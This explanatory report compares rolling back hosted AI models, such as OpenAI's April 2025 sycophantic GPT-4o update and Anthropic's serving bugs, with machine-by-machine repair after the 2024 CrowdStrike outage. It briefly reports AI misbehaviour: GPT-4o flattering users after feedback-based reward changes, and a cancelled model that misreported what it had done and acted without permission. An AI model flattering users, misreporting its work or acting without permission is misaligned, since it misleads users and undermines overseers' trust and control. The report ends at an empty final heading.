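# Recovering from a faulty AI update: central model rollback compared with repair of individual machines

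## What does it mean to roll back a model or repair an endpoint?

A rollback returns a system to an earlier version that worked. In April 2025 OpenAI removed an update that had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter people, and put the previous model back. It did this from one place for a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Nine months earlier, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike had crashed an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices. CIO Dive reported that technicians at United Airlines alone had to repair more than 26,000 computers and devices one at a time, in 365 airports.

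OpenAI's faulty model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled, while CrowdStrike's faulty file ran on its customers' computers. This explains most of the difference in the recovery work.

### Where the software runs

ChatGPT relies on a hosted model, which runs on servers controlled by its provider or a cloud partner and which people reach over a network. The core of such a model is its weights, the stored numbers that training produces. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* describes weights and parameters as encoding the system's knowledge and guiding how it turns an input into a response. Anyone with a copy of the weights and hardware large enough for them can run the model.

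Someone who types a question into the ChatGPT phone app holds no such copy. The app sends the text to a data centre, where a load balancer (a program that spreads work across machines) passes it to one of many servers with the weights already in memory. That server computes the answer and sends it back to the phone. The provider can change the model without changing anything on the phone, by loading other weights onto its servers and directing new requests to that version.

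A provider runs a model's weights together with serving software, called the inference stack, and usually a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's text. A fault can be in any of these. For 56.5 hours in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, gave worse answers than usual to some requests. Willison noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that the cause was a botched upgrade of the inference stack, which Anthropic rolled back.

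An endpoint is a machine at the edge of a network, such as a laptop, shop till, phone, vehicle or robot. Here the term also covers servers that a customer runs, when someone has to repair them one at a time. To update endpoints, the vendor publishes a file, which a program on each machine downloads and saves to disk. The machine then works from its own copy.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company updates detection rules in its "sensor", the program on customers' computers. Staff prepare the rules in a cloud system, which checks them and sends them out as "channel files". The sensor writes each file to disk, and one of its components then reads it. The file behind the crashes was a channel file, which held configuration data and no program code or AI model. The sensor does carry machine-learning models, but these ship only with its full releases.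 A bug in the cloud system's checking program let the faulty file through. The cloud system did not crash, and the company told customers in its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* that the system was operating normally. The crashes happened on customers' computers, which had the file on their own disks.

### Five actions that pass for one

People use "fix", "pull" and "roll back" loosely for several different things. Even a trade publication can confuse them. IT Brew corrected *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams?* (2025) the day after publishing it, to make clear that CrowdStrike had pushed out an automated fix.

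Halting a service means switching it off so that nobody can use any version of it. Meta did this in July 2026 when it removed an AI feature from Instagram after complaints about privacy (Lacsina, *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*). Halting doesn't require a good earlier version, so it is the fallback when the provider doubts that one exists. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposed incident-response plan for AI companies, allows for shutting down previous models as well when it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

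Rolling back keeps the service running on an older version. For example, if a shop's new checkout page rejects valid cards, the web team can restore last week's page. Customers can then pay again, but the page also loses any other changes made since last week.

A third option is to leave the new version in place and release a fix for it. OpenAI did this in July 2026 after a redesign of ChatGPT's desktop app annoyed users. Its patch restored people's conversation history and made it simpler to switch between modes (Priyadarshini, 2026, *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign*). A fix takes longer to prepare than a rollback because somebody has to understand the fault and then test software that has never run in public. To roll back, engineers only have to believe that the latest change caused the trouble, but sometimes they don't. *Failures and Fixes* (2020),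 a study of how software teams respond to outages, describes responders who left the faulty release running because they could not see how it would have caused the damage.

Engineers on call work to tight deadlines, and they try quick measures such as rollback first. The incidents in *Failures and Fixes* are too few to show much about this preference, with a corrected release helping to resolve seven and a rollback five. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines far more incidents, from the generative AI services of Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. Its results suggest that engineers favour speed. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to code.

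Withdrawing an update stops further copies from going out. When an app store takes down a broken version of a game, nobody else can download it, but phones that already have it keep it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file 78 minutes after release, and computers that came online later did not crash. The company's engineers wrote that they had "reverted those changes". On a hosted service, that would mean recovery was nearly complete. But CrowdStrike had reverted only what its distribution system sent out, and the same notice gave manual steps for machines that were still crashing.

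Those steps belong to the fifth action, repairing machines that have already installed the update. A household example is reinstalling a printer driver after an update breaks the printer. For the crashed Windows machines, Microsoft's *KB5042429* offered a tool that technicians ran from boot media, such as a USB stick. If the disk was encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker, they might also have to type its 48-digit recovery key before the repair could begin.

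The provider of a hosted model holds all the copies, so it can withdraw a bad version and repair the running copies in a single operation. On endpoints, these are separate steps, and a vendor can withdraw a faulty update within an hour while its customers have barely begun to repair their machines. Remediation is all the work of returning an affected machine to a working state, whether by rollback or other means.

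### The stages of a recovery

Incident-response specialists divide recovery into steps. Chen and colleagues use four: detection, triage (finding the team responsible), diagnosis and mitigation. O'Brien and colleagues begin earlier, with preparation, and go on to monitoring, execution and follow-up. Both schemes suit an operator who controls the running system, and O'Brien and colleagues say their plan does not work for models whose weights are public. When an operator has that control, a correction takes effect almost as soon as it is issued. A comparison with endpoints has to separate issuing the correction from its taking effect, which gives five stages: noticing the fault, deciding what to do, issuing the correction, the correction reaching each copy, and restoring the work that depended on the software.

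A fault is often harder to notice in a hosted AI model than in a crashed computer. A crashed computer may show a blue screen, but a model that flatters its users keeps answering, and its servers still pass their health checks. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services. The AI incidents also took longer to mitigate, averaging 1.12 units of time compared with 0.65 (the company does not disclose the real durations). This is partly because the AI services were new, with nearly half still in development or preview. Even so, the findings show that central hosting does not make every recovery quick from start to finish.

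Whoever decides has to weigh the harm of the fault against the harm of interrupting the service, and needs the authority to act on that judgement.

The correction then has to reach the systems that need it. OpenAI took about 24 hours to move all its traffic back to the older model, a pace it chose for stability, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). CrowdStrike had a replacement available within 78 minutes, but ten days passed before it could report, in its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) notice, that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

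A business can remain disrupted even after its machines start up properly. Delta Air Lines told customers that after its staff had repaired and rebooted each system by hand, its applications needed more time to synchronise. The application that ensures every flight has a full crew took the longest.

This comparison covers the last three stages: issuing the correction, getting it to each copy, and restoring dependent work. It excludes the time people take to notice a fault and decide on a response, which depends mostly on the kind of fault and how the company is run. Including that time would make a hosted rollback look slow because flattery is hard to detect, which has nothing to do with how hard the rollback was.

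### Four conditions for an easy rollback

How quickly those three stages go depends on whether a usable earlier version exists, whether the recovery path works, whether someone has the authority to use it, and whether reversing the update would break anything that depends on it. This list is this report's own way of organizing the evidence and doesn't appear in this form in any source cited here.

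Rolling back a model requires an earlier version that still exists, still runs, and does not have the fault. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o, users protested, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said it would bring GPT-4o back (Platformer, *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*). He could promise this because OpenAI still had the old weights. However, going back one release does not remove a flaw that entered two releases ago.

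A recovery path is the working channel through which a correction reaches a running copy. For a hosted model, the path runs through the provider's own data centres, and a badly behaved model does not normally block it. An endpoint usually has to download the correction itself, so a fault that stops the machine can also block the path. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, some affected machines could still download the corrected file. Stanford University's *CrowdStrike Outage* page told staff and students that a computer might need several reboots before it stayed connected long enough to do so, and that one that then ran for more than 15 minutes had probably received the file. Machines that could not download it needed hands-on repair.

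Recovery requires the authority to make a change as well as a channel for delivering it. A provider can switch a hosted model for all users without asking them, provided that someone in the company has the power to order it. O'Brien and colleagues want AI developers to decide in advance who has that power, and they cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the line stop production. Endpoint owners have some control over updates to their machines. Before the outage, CrowdStrike's customers could keep the sensor software one or two releases behind, but the faulty file came through a separate channel that they did not control. They can now also pin a machine to a particular version of the content sent through that channel, IT Brew reports. A pin that blocks a bad file will presumably also block its replacement until the customer removes the pin. Once outsiders have downloaded a model's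 weights, the developer has no authority over those copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists updating safeguards, revoking access and discontinuing the model among the powers that a host has but loses over each downloaded copy.

The last condition concerns what has come to depend on the new version. Data may be in a new format, or other programs may rely on a new feature. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018), a study of failures in cloud systems, points out that some applications cannot tolerate a return to an earlier saved state, so engineers have to write a "corrector" that repairs the damaged state in place. The problem grows the longer a version is in use. Microsoft withdrew its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been out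 long enough for much to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw models that are relied on more heavily. People can also come to depend on a model. Some of those who protested the loss of GPT-4o said it had helped them through anxiety and depression.

Whether the software runs on a server or an endpoint is only a rough guide to whether these conditions hold. An executive at HP, which manages 79,000 PCs, told CIO Dive that on the night of the outage its technicians wrote a patch that loaded before CrowdStrike's file and overrode it. By HP's count, they saved 86% of the machines, all of them endpoints, before most of their American users were awake. Some servers also needed manual repair. CrowdStrike's sensor had crashed Windows servers and virtual machines as well as PCs, so Microsoft built its recovery tool for all three.

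## Why did the CrowdStrike repair need hands on machines after the bad file was withdrawn?

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and replaced it with a good one at 05:27. Only Windows machines that were running version 7.11 or later of its sensor and were online during those 78 minutes could receive the faulty file. Some customers learned of the crashes only after the correction was out. At ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina, the first reports of crashed computers came at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after the replacement. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group closed its command centre about 30 hours later.

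During those hours the good file was available to download, but the crashed computers often crashed again before the download finished.

### A list one value too short

Windows programs pass data to one another through channels called named pipes. Attackers use them too, and in February 2024 CrowdStrike enabled its sensor to monitor them. Code inside the sensor collects facts about each use of a pipe, and rules in Channel File 291 describe the suspicious patterns. Keeping the rules in a separate file lets CrowdStrike respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. The company updates its channel files several times a day, according to its *Technical Details* (2024).

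CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The rule definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for more than four months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's tests didn't catch the mistake because they also used a wildcard in that field.

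One of the two rules that CrowdStrike added on 19 July required a real comparison in the 21st field. The sensor had a list of only 20 entries, so it read whatever was in memory past the end of the list, an error called an out-of-bounds read.

In an ordinary program, such an error usually closes only that program. The sensor's code, however, was running in the kernel, the core of Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that kernel code "cannot fail and restart like a normal user application". CrowdStrike had designed this part of the sensor to handle errors in the files it read, but according to Windows' diagnosis of the crash, error-handling code cannot catch this type of fault, so Windows stopped and showed a blue screen.

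Security companies run code in the kernel despite this risk because a program there can see activity across the whole machine, is harder for malware to switch off, and can start before the malware does. CrowdStrike's driver (the part of the sensor that runs in the kernel) loads early in the start-up sequence, before ordinary programs run. This meant that restarting a crashed machine did not clear the fault. The bad file was still on the disk, and the sensor read it at every restart and crashed the machine again, leaving it in a boot loop.

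### Downloading the fix before the next crash

Each time the machine started, the sensor loaded the bad file, and the machine crashed when Windows next notified the sensor of the kind of activity that the new rules covered. Between those two events, the machine might connect to the network and the sensor might download the corrected file. That download was enough to fix the machine, because the sensor uses the newer file even when the old one remains in the same folder, as CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) notes. If the crash came first, the machine restarted and the sequence began again.

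The gap presumably varied slightly between starts, so a reboot could work after several had failed. Organisations gave different advice on how many times to try. ECU Health told staff to reboot twice. Southern Cross University asked for at least four restarts in its *Dell PC self-help process to fix the BSoD (Blue Screen of Death)*. Microsoft suggested up to 15 for virtual machines in its Azure cloud, according to 404 Media's *To Fix CrowdStrike Blue Screen of Death Simply Reboot 15 Straight Times*. Stanford University IT warned that it might take 15 to 20.

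Restarting a machine many times could help. If a machine has a one-in-ten chance of fetching the corrected file at each start, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* starts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19% for two starts and 79% for 15. This assumes that each start is independent of the others. A laptop that needs a minute to join a Wi-Fi network but crashes after 30 seconds will fail every time.

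The speed of the connection therefore mattered. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), its alert that day, strongly recommended plugging machines into a wired network before rebooting, because a wired connection would get them online considerably faster than Wi-Fi.

On 23 July CrowdStrike tried again to fix machines remotely, by adding the bad file to the known-bad list in its cloud. This didn't involve sending out any new software or channel files. CrowdStrike said it could automatically recover some looping machines if they had strong network connectivity. Presumably the sensor would then remove the file from use, as it does with malware. But a machine still had to reach CrowdStrike's cloud before it crashed, and customers had already been repairing computers for four days.

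### Deleting one file by hand

If rebooting did not work, somebody had to delete the bad file. This would take seconds on a working computer, but the technician first had to reach the disk without starting Windows in the normal way. Microsoft's instructions, *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints causing an 0x50 or 0x7E error message*, go through it in detail. In outline, the technician had to:

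1. Bring up the Windows recovery screen. It appears by itself after three failed starts, according to the University of Illinois' *HOWTO*, which suggests turning the computer on and walking away for a bit.
2. Go through several menus and restart the machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows that loads only essential drivers and so leaves out CrowdStrike's.
3. Enter the BitLocker recovery key, if the screen asks for it.
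4. Sign in, open a command window, go to the folder C:\Windows\System32\drivers\CrowdStrike and delete every file whose name matches C-00000291*.sys.
5. Restart normally. The sensor starts without the bad file and can then download the good one.

Anyone comfortable with a command line could do this, but someone had to be at each machine. A company with a thousand laptops stuck in a reboot loop had to repeat the steps a thousand times.

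Microsoft's recovery tool shortened the work, but someone still had to take a USB stick to each machine. In the version that Microsoft (2024) recommended, the technician used the stick to start the crashed machine in WinPE, a small version of Windows, and entered the recovery key if the disk was encrypted. A script then deleted the faulty file. The technician did not need an administrator's password or have to know the commands.

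### Why the repair called for a 48-digit key

BitLocker encrypts the disk to protect data from thieves, and on most business machines the user never notices it. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds what is needed to unlock the disk and releases it during a normal start. If the start-up differs from usual, BitLocker keeps the disk locked until someone enters the recovery key. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists some common triggers, including too many wrong PINs and a change in the order in which the machine tries disks at start-up.

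BitLocker was working as intended when it held up the repair. Technicians were starting laptops from USB sticks to delete part of the security software, which a thief might also do, and BitLocker cannot distinguish a technician from a thief.

Each recovery key belongs to one computer, as Microsoft's *Recover a BitLocker-encrypted drive* explains, so a technician could not use a single key across an office. Organisations commonly keep the keys in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers, or in its cloud counterpart, Entra ID. People with their own PCs may find theirs in their Microsoft account. If nobody saved the key, Microsoft's support staff cannot retrieve or recreate it, according to *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key*.

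Access to the recovery keys varied between employers. Stanford let people look up the key for a managed computer themselves. At Southern Cross University only technical staff could see the keys, so every locked machine required a request to the helpdesk. Typing the 48 digits was also a burden. Grant Thornton Australia, an accounting firm, had hundreds of crashed PCs and more than 100 crashed servers. One of its engineers remembered that a starting PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard, so a scanner could enter the keys. TechSpot reported that he bought one from an office supply shop and that the company was running again within a few hours. CrowdStrike's *Building Falcon Windows Host Recovery ISOs* (2024) describes another way to avoid the typing, a bootable repair image that could carry a list of the organisation's keys.

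TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported that some organisations could not readily get their recovery keys because of the outage itself. Active Directory, which can store these keys, runs on Windows servers, and the update had crashed Windows servers too. One administrator wrote online at the time that the company's keys were in a service that nobody could log in to because its Active Directory was down. The post was anonymous and cannot be checked, but the problem it describes follows from the design. An organisation with this problem has to repair the directory server first. If that server's disk is also encrypted, the organisation needs a copy of the server's key from somewhere else.

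It is hard to tell how common missing keys were. The University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024) quotes one of its Windows security researchers as saying that many IT administrators did not have access to their keys, but gives no count. S-RM (2024), a consultancy that wrote to clients on the day of the outage, ranked missing keys as the worst of four scenarios and warned that businesses might have to rebuild large numbers of systems from scratch.

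Many of those machines could be repaired without the key. On 20 July CrowdStrike published a procedure that it called experimental, *BitLocker recovery without recovery keys* (2024). The technician skips both requests for the key, opens a command window from the recovery screen, and sets an option that makes Windows start in safe mode next time. Setting the option does not require access to the encrypted disk. The machine then restarts from its own disk as usual, and the TPM unlocks the disk. The technician signs in, deletes the file, and switches the option off.

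Pascal Gujer, a security researcher who tested the safe-mode method on a virtual machine, told TechTarget that it did not break BitLocker's protection, since safe mode still requires a login. The technician needed a local administrator's password instead of the recovery key, as well as the start-up PIN if the owner had set BitLocker to require one. Machines with certain disk arrangements needed a settings change first, and CrowdStrike warned that the steps would not work on some configurations. Microsoft soon added the same approach to its USB tool as an alternative for machines whose recovery keys nobody could find.

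### Reaching the disk from another computer

Network booting seems to be a way to avoid visiting each desk, because a machine loads its first software from a server on the local network, and one server can offer the repair program to many computers. Microsoft added this option to its tool on 21 July for machines that could not start from a USB stick.

Network booting removed the need for a USB stick but could still require a technician at the machine. The crashed machine had to be on a wired connection, usually on the same section of the network as the server. Microsoft noted that the method worked best when staff could easily move the server between sections. Unless the owner had already enabled network booting, somebody also had to go to the machine and change its start-up settings. If the disk was encrypted, the repair still required the recovery key, or a person had to sign in to safe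 mode and run the commands.

Virtual machines in a cloud data centre were easier to repair. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and its owner can move its disk to another machine through a web page. When Windows crashed on a virtual server, an administrator could attach the disk to a healthy server, delete the bad file and put the disk back. CrowdStrike also suggested restoring a copy of the disk saved before 04:09 UTC, though this would lose anything the server had written since the copy was made.

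Administrators could automate this with a script from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. For each crashed server, the script started a temporary helper machine, attached the server's disk to it, deleted the faulty file and returned the disk. A customer could run the script on a whole group of servers, but needed enough spare capacity for the helpers, and stopping a server erased any data in its temporary storage. If the customer had used BitLocker inside the virtual machine, a manual repair still required the password or recovery key.

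Microsoft's Azure had a similar script, which KaushalGhai (2024) reduced to three commands in *Recovery options for Azure Virtual Machines (VM) affected by CrowdStrike Falcon agent*. One customer commented that it worked well on machines created in Azure but failed at the last step on machines the company had moved there from its own premises. If the customer agreed, Microsoft itself could also change a virtual machine's start-up configuration so that the machine stayed up long enough to download the corrected file.

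Cloud servers crashed in the same way as laptops, but they were easier to repair because the cloud provider's own software was still running underneath them. Administrators could use that software to reach the servers' disks without using Windows.

### How many machines needed a technician at ECU Health

ECU Health's records show that most of its crashed computers did not need a visit, although news reports often stated that every crashed machine did. TweakTown's *$58 idea solves Windows outage problem saving countless painful hours* described safe mode as the only fix and said that somebody had to be physically present to start it. S-RM told its clients much the same on 19 July, but said a patch might help.

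Dennis and colleagues report 8,647 blue-screen crashes at ECU Health on 19 July, which they equate to roughly 60% of its 14,500 or so endpoints. Most of the affected workstations recovered after a reboot once the corrected file was available, but technicians had to repair 729 devices by hand, equal to about 8.4% of the crash count.

The true share may be somewhat higher. The 8,647 figure counts crashes, so if some machines crashed more than once, fewer machines were affected. The group also wiped and reinstalled about 150 thin clients (simple terminals that rely on a central server) and 100 workstations used to manage mobile devices. If these were not among the 729, the share rises to 11.3%. "Recovered after a reboot" can also mean that a nurse held down a power button twice during a shift, which takes no technical skill or recovery key but does require a person at the machine.

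Repairing the 729 machines took most of a day, and part of the work was finding them. Information staff telephoned the manager or charge nurse of every unit to ask which machines were down, then went to the wards to help. They put sticky notes marked "reported" on crashed computers so colleagues would not log them again. The technicians mostly started machines in safe mode and deleted the file, using a BitLocker key where necessary. They started some workstations in Linux from a USB stick, and reinstalled machines when nothing else worked. ECU Health recovered most of its devices within 24 hours.

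The repair might have been faster if it had started earlier. Staff had traced the crashes to CrowdStrike by 4:45 a.m., but the email advising everyone to reboot twice did not go out until 8:20, almost seven hours after the good file became available. The hospitals kept working. The electronic health record stayed up throughout, partly because the crashes came at night, when few people were using the servers that deliver it. Many of the phones ECU Health had recently given its clinical staff also still worked, so nurses could record medication when the nearest computer was down.

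Some servers were easy to repair because a restart removed the bad file. ECU Health uses about 700 Windows servers to deliver applications, including the health record, to users' screens, and the update hit about a third of them. These servers are non-persistent, which means that at each restart they load a clean copy of the whole system, called a "golden image", and discard any changes from the last session. After restarting, they could download the corrected file. Before the bad file was withdrawn at 05:27 UTC, a restarted server could have downloaded it again. ECU Health also has persistent servers, which keep their changes between restarts, and the affected ones needed the same safe-mode repair as a desktop PC.

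ECU Health's experience shows that the hands-on share could be under a tenth, or not much over it, in an organisation where more than half the computers had crashed. But one hospital group's figure can't be applied to the whole outage. United Airlines, with its 26,000 individual repairs, evidently had a much harder time, and a company whose staff worked from home on Wi-Fi would probably have had a larger hands-on share than a hospital with wired desktops.

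### Which condition failed

A usable version existed from 05:27 UTC, which met one of the four conditions for an easy rollback. Nothing had come to depend on the faulty rules, so a technician could delete them without breaking anything else. CrowdStrike and its customers also mostly had the authority they needed, since CrowdStrike could send a correction without asking anyone and customers were free to repair their own machines. The exception was when a disk was locked and nobody could find the key or a working administrator's password, which shut out even the rightful owner.

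Machines needed hands-on repair because CrowdStrike's correction could reach them only through the sensor, which needed Windows to be running, and the sensor was crashing Windows. Cloud servers could also be repaired through the provider's software, and ECU Health's non-persistent servers could restart from a clean image. An ordinary PC in July 2024 had neither option unless its owner had already set up something like network booting. Microsoft has since added a remote repair feature, Quick Machine Recovery, to the recovery screen where many of these machines ended up.

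## How does a provider roll back a hosted model, and what does that leave unrepaired?

To roll back a faulty hosted model, a provider needs a stored copy of the old weights and enough computers to run it on, but it has no crashed machines to visit.

### Putting the old weights back

Engineers can replace a model in stages. They take a group of servers out of use, load the old weights onto them, check that they answer properly, and set the load balancer to send them requests. They repeat this with each group until nobody is using the faulty version.

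Loading takes a while because the models are large. Anthropic's models are too big for one chip, so each copy runs across tens of chips or more, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Every chip has to receive its part of the weights before that copy can answer questions.

The speed of a rollback can depend even more on spare capacity. Suppose a provider runs a model on 1,000 servers and can do without 50 of them at a time. If each group of 50 takes half an hour to empty, reload and check, the rollback takes 20 rounds, or ten hours. If the provider had kept another 1,000 servers running the old version, a setup called blue-green deployment, it could redirect the traffic in minutes. AWS describes this kind of rollback as nearly instantaneous but warns that infrastructure costs double while both environments are running. AI chips are expensive, so a provider is unlikely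 to leave half of them idle for long.

A rushed rollback can also cause an outage, because the servers running the old version will be overloaded if the provider sends them traffic before enough of them are ready.

An engineer can change the system prompt without loading different weights. After a single edit, the next request will use the new wording. However, the weights keep any tendency they acquired in training, so an instruction not to flatter people works against a tendency to flatter without removing it.

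### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI used both methods on the flattering version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memories and newer data. One change used ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as an additional reward signal, a score that steers training towards some answers and away from others. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

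OpenAI's checks before release included no test for flattery. The tests it did run looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI monitored early reactions to the update for two days, and by Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back before paying users did, as Peters reported in *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update*.

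The faulty version was in use for about five days, from its first release to the end of the rollback. The rollback took only the last day, and detecting the fault took most of the time before it.

The rollback also took away the more recent data, which OpenAI would have to release again without the flattery.

In June 2025, OpenAI also rolled back an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute the rollback to a rise in content flags, which automated monitoring had detected. No automated alert had caught the flattery in April, presumably because OpenAI had not yet built one for it.

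### One company, several services

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The models run on three kinds of chip, each of which needs its own adjustments. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs in the serving software made some answers worse, although the model weights were sound.

The earliest bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long documents. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing rules and began releasing the fix on 4 September. It finished on its own service and Google's by 16 September, but was still working on Amazon's when it published its account.

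A provider that sells through partners may have to deliver the same correction several times, and the last customers can wait almost two weeks longer than the first. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log for its own service, gives 4 September as the end of the fault. Few customers would have noticed the delay, since misrouted requests on Bedrock had peaked at only 0.18%.

Anthropic rolled back the changes behind the other two bugs, one model at a time. One of those changes was apparently the faulty upgrade that affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. It occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The problem was gone from Opus 4.1 by 28 August but lasted until 2 September in Sonnet 4.

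The third bug sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. Anthropic rolled back the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and announced five days later that it had resolved the issue. Users' complaints then led it to find the same fault in an older model, Opus 3, and it rolled back the change there on 12 September. It also reversed the change on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers had never reproduced the bug in that model.

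The rollback did not permanently fix this third bug. Anthropic's engineers had written a workaround for a related problem in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. Restoring the earlier code presumably hid the bug again. To get rid of it, Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method of picking the most likely words, and began working on a fix with the compiler's developers.

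### A sound model behind a faulty program

In March and April 2026 Anthropic had to correct software on its users' side. Claude Code is a coding assistant that developers install on their own computers. It selects what to send to the hosted model and carries out the model's file reads and edits. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints to three changes in this program and two related products. Customers who used the same models through the company's API, its interface for other software, were unaffected.

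On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. Users found the answers less intelligent, and the company restored the old default on 7 April. In January, OpenAI had accidentally shortened ChatGPT's "Extended" thinking time, and it restored the setting 25 days later.

Anthropic's second change, on 26 March, applied to sessions resumed after more than an hour away. To save time, the program was supposed to drop the model's old reasoning once, when the session resumed. A bug made it keep dropping reasoning on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, in version 2.1.101.

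On 16 April Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had tested the line for weeks without seeing any harm. It then ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the line in version 2.1.116, released on 20 April.

At least two of the three corrections therefore reached users in a new version of the program. Anthropic gives no version number for the change of 7 April, which may have come in a release or from its servers. The prompt correction spread more slowly than OpenAI's had a year earlier. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's prompt on its own servers, so it could change the prompt for everyone on a Sunday night. Anthropic's correction came with a release of Claude Code, so users kept the old wording until they had the new version, and sessions that were already open probably kept it until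 they were restarted.

This was an endpoint repair, but an easy one, because Claude Code could still start, go online and download its own replacement. Many of the Windows machines that crashed in 2024 could not download a fix this way.

One user reported on Reddit that the instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", but the line Anthropic had promised to remove set limits of 25 and 100 words. The user may have found other instructions that Anthropic never said it would remove, so the report is weaker evidence than InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* suggests when it treats it as independent confirmation.

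### Other ways to correct a released model

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed "deployment corrections" with catastrophes in mind. Developers can block particular users or admit only approved ones, and limit how often people use the model. They can also remove abilities, for instance by filtering the model's answers or preventing it from acting on its own, and forbid uses in which a failure might hurt somebody. The last resort is to shut the model down. Developers can combine these measures and set some to take effect automatically when a fault might spread too fast for people to respond.

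Some of these corrections work where restoring the old weights would not. In one hypothetical case, a company raises customers' hourly request limit, which makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent. Somebody uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. Older weights might have been just as dangerous under the higher limit.

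O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to arrange fallbacks for customers who depend on a model, such as a less capable system or human staff. They suggest stating in customers' contracts that the developer may withdraw the model, so that nobody can object that it had no right to.

Many leading developers now have safety frameworks, and California has required large developers to publish theirs since January 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares these frameworks with government rules in China, Europe and the United States. Under a typical framework, a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and adds safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold. Zhang and colleagues match these steps to prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of China's four-phase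 emergency scheme. Rollback belongs to the later phases, response and recovery. The researchers say they are more interested in preventing emergencies than in responding to them.

Some commitments and rules apply after release. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to take "timely measures for remediation" when they find risks. California's law gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the European Union's code of practice allows two days to report the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure. But none of these provisions would require a company to keep an earlier version of its model ready to run, so a company could report an incident on time without having one.

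OpenAI corrected two models in autumn 2026 without a rollback. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done and would continue with a task without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). No customers relied on the model, so OpenAI had nothing to reverse for them.

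The other correction, on 29 October, also addressed flattery. OpenAI released a new update to make GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT shorter and less flattering, but left the main GPT-6 model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. A rollback suits a fault that arrives suddenly in one update, as in April 2025. If a model has had a fault since its launch, the only earlier version without it may be a different and less capable model.

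### What the faulty version has already done

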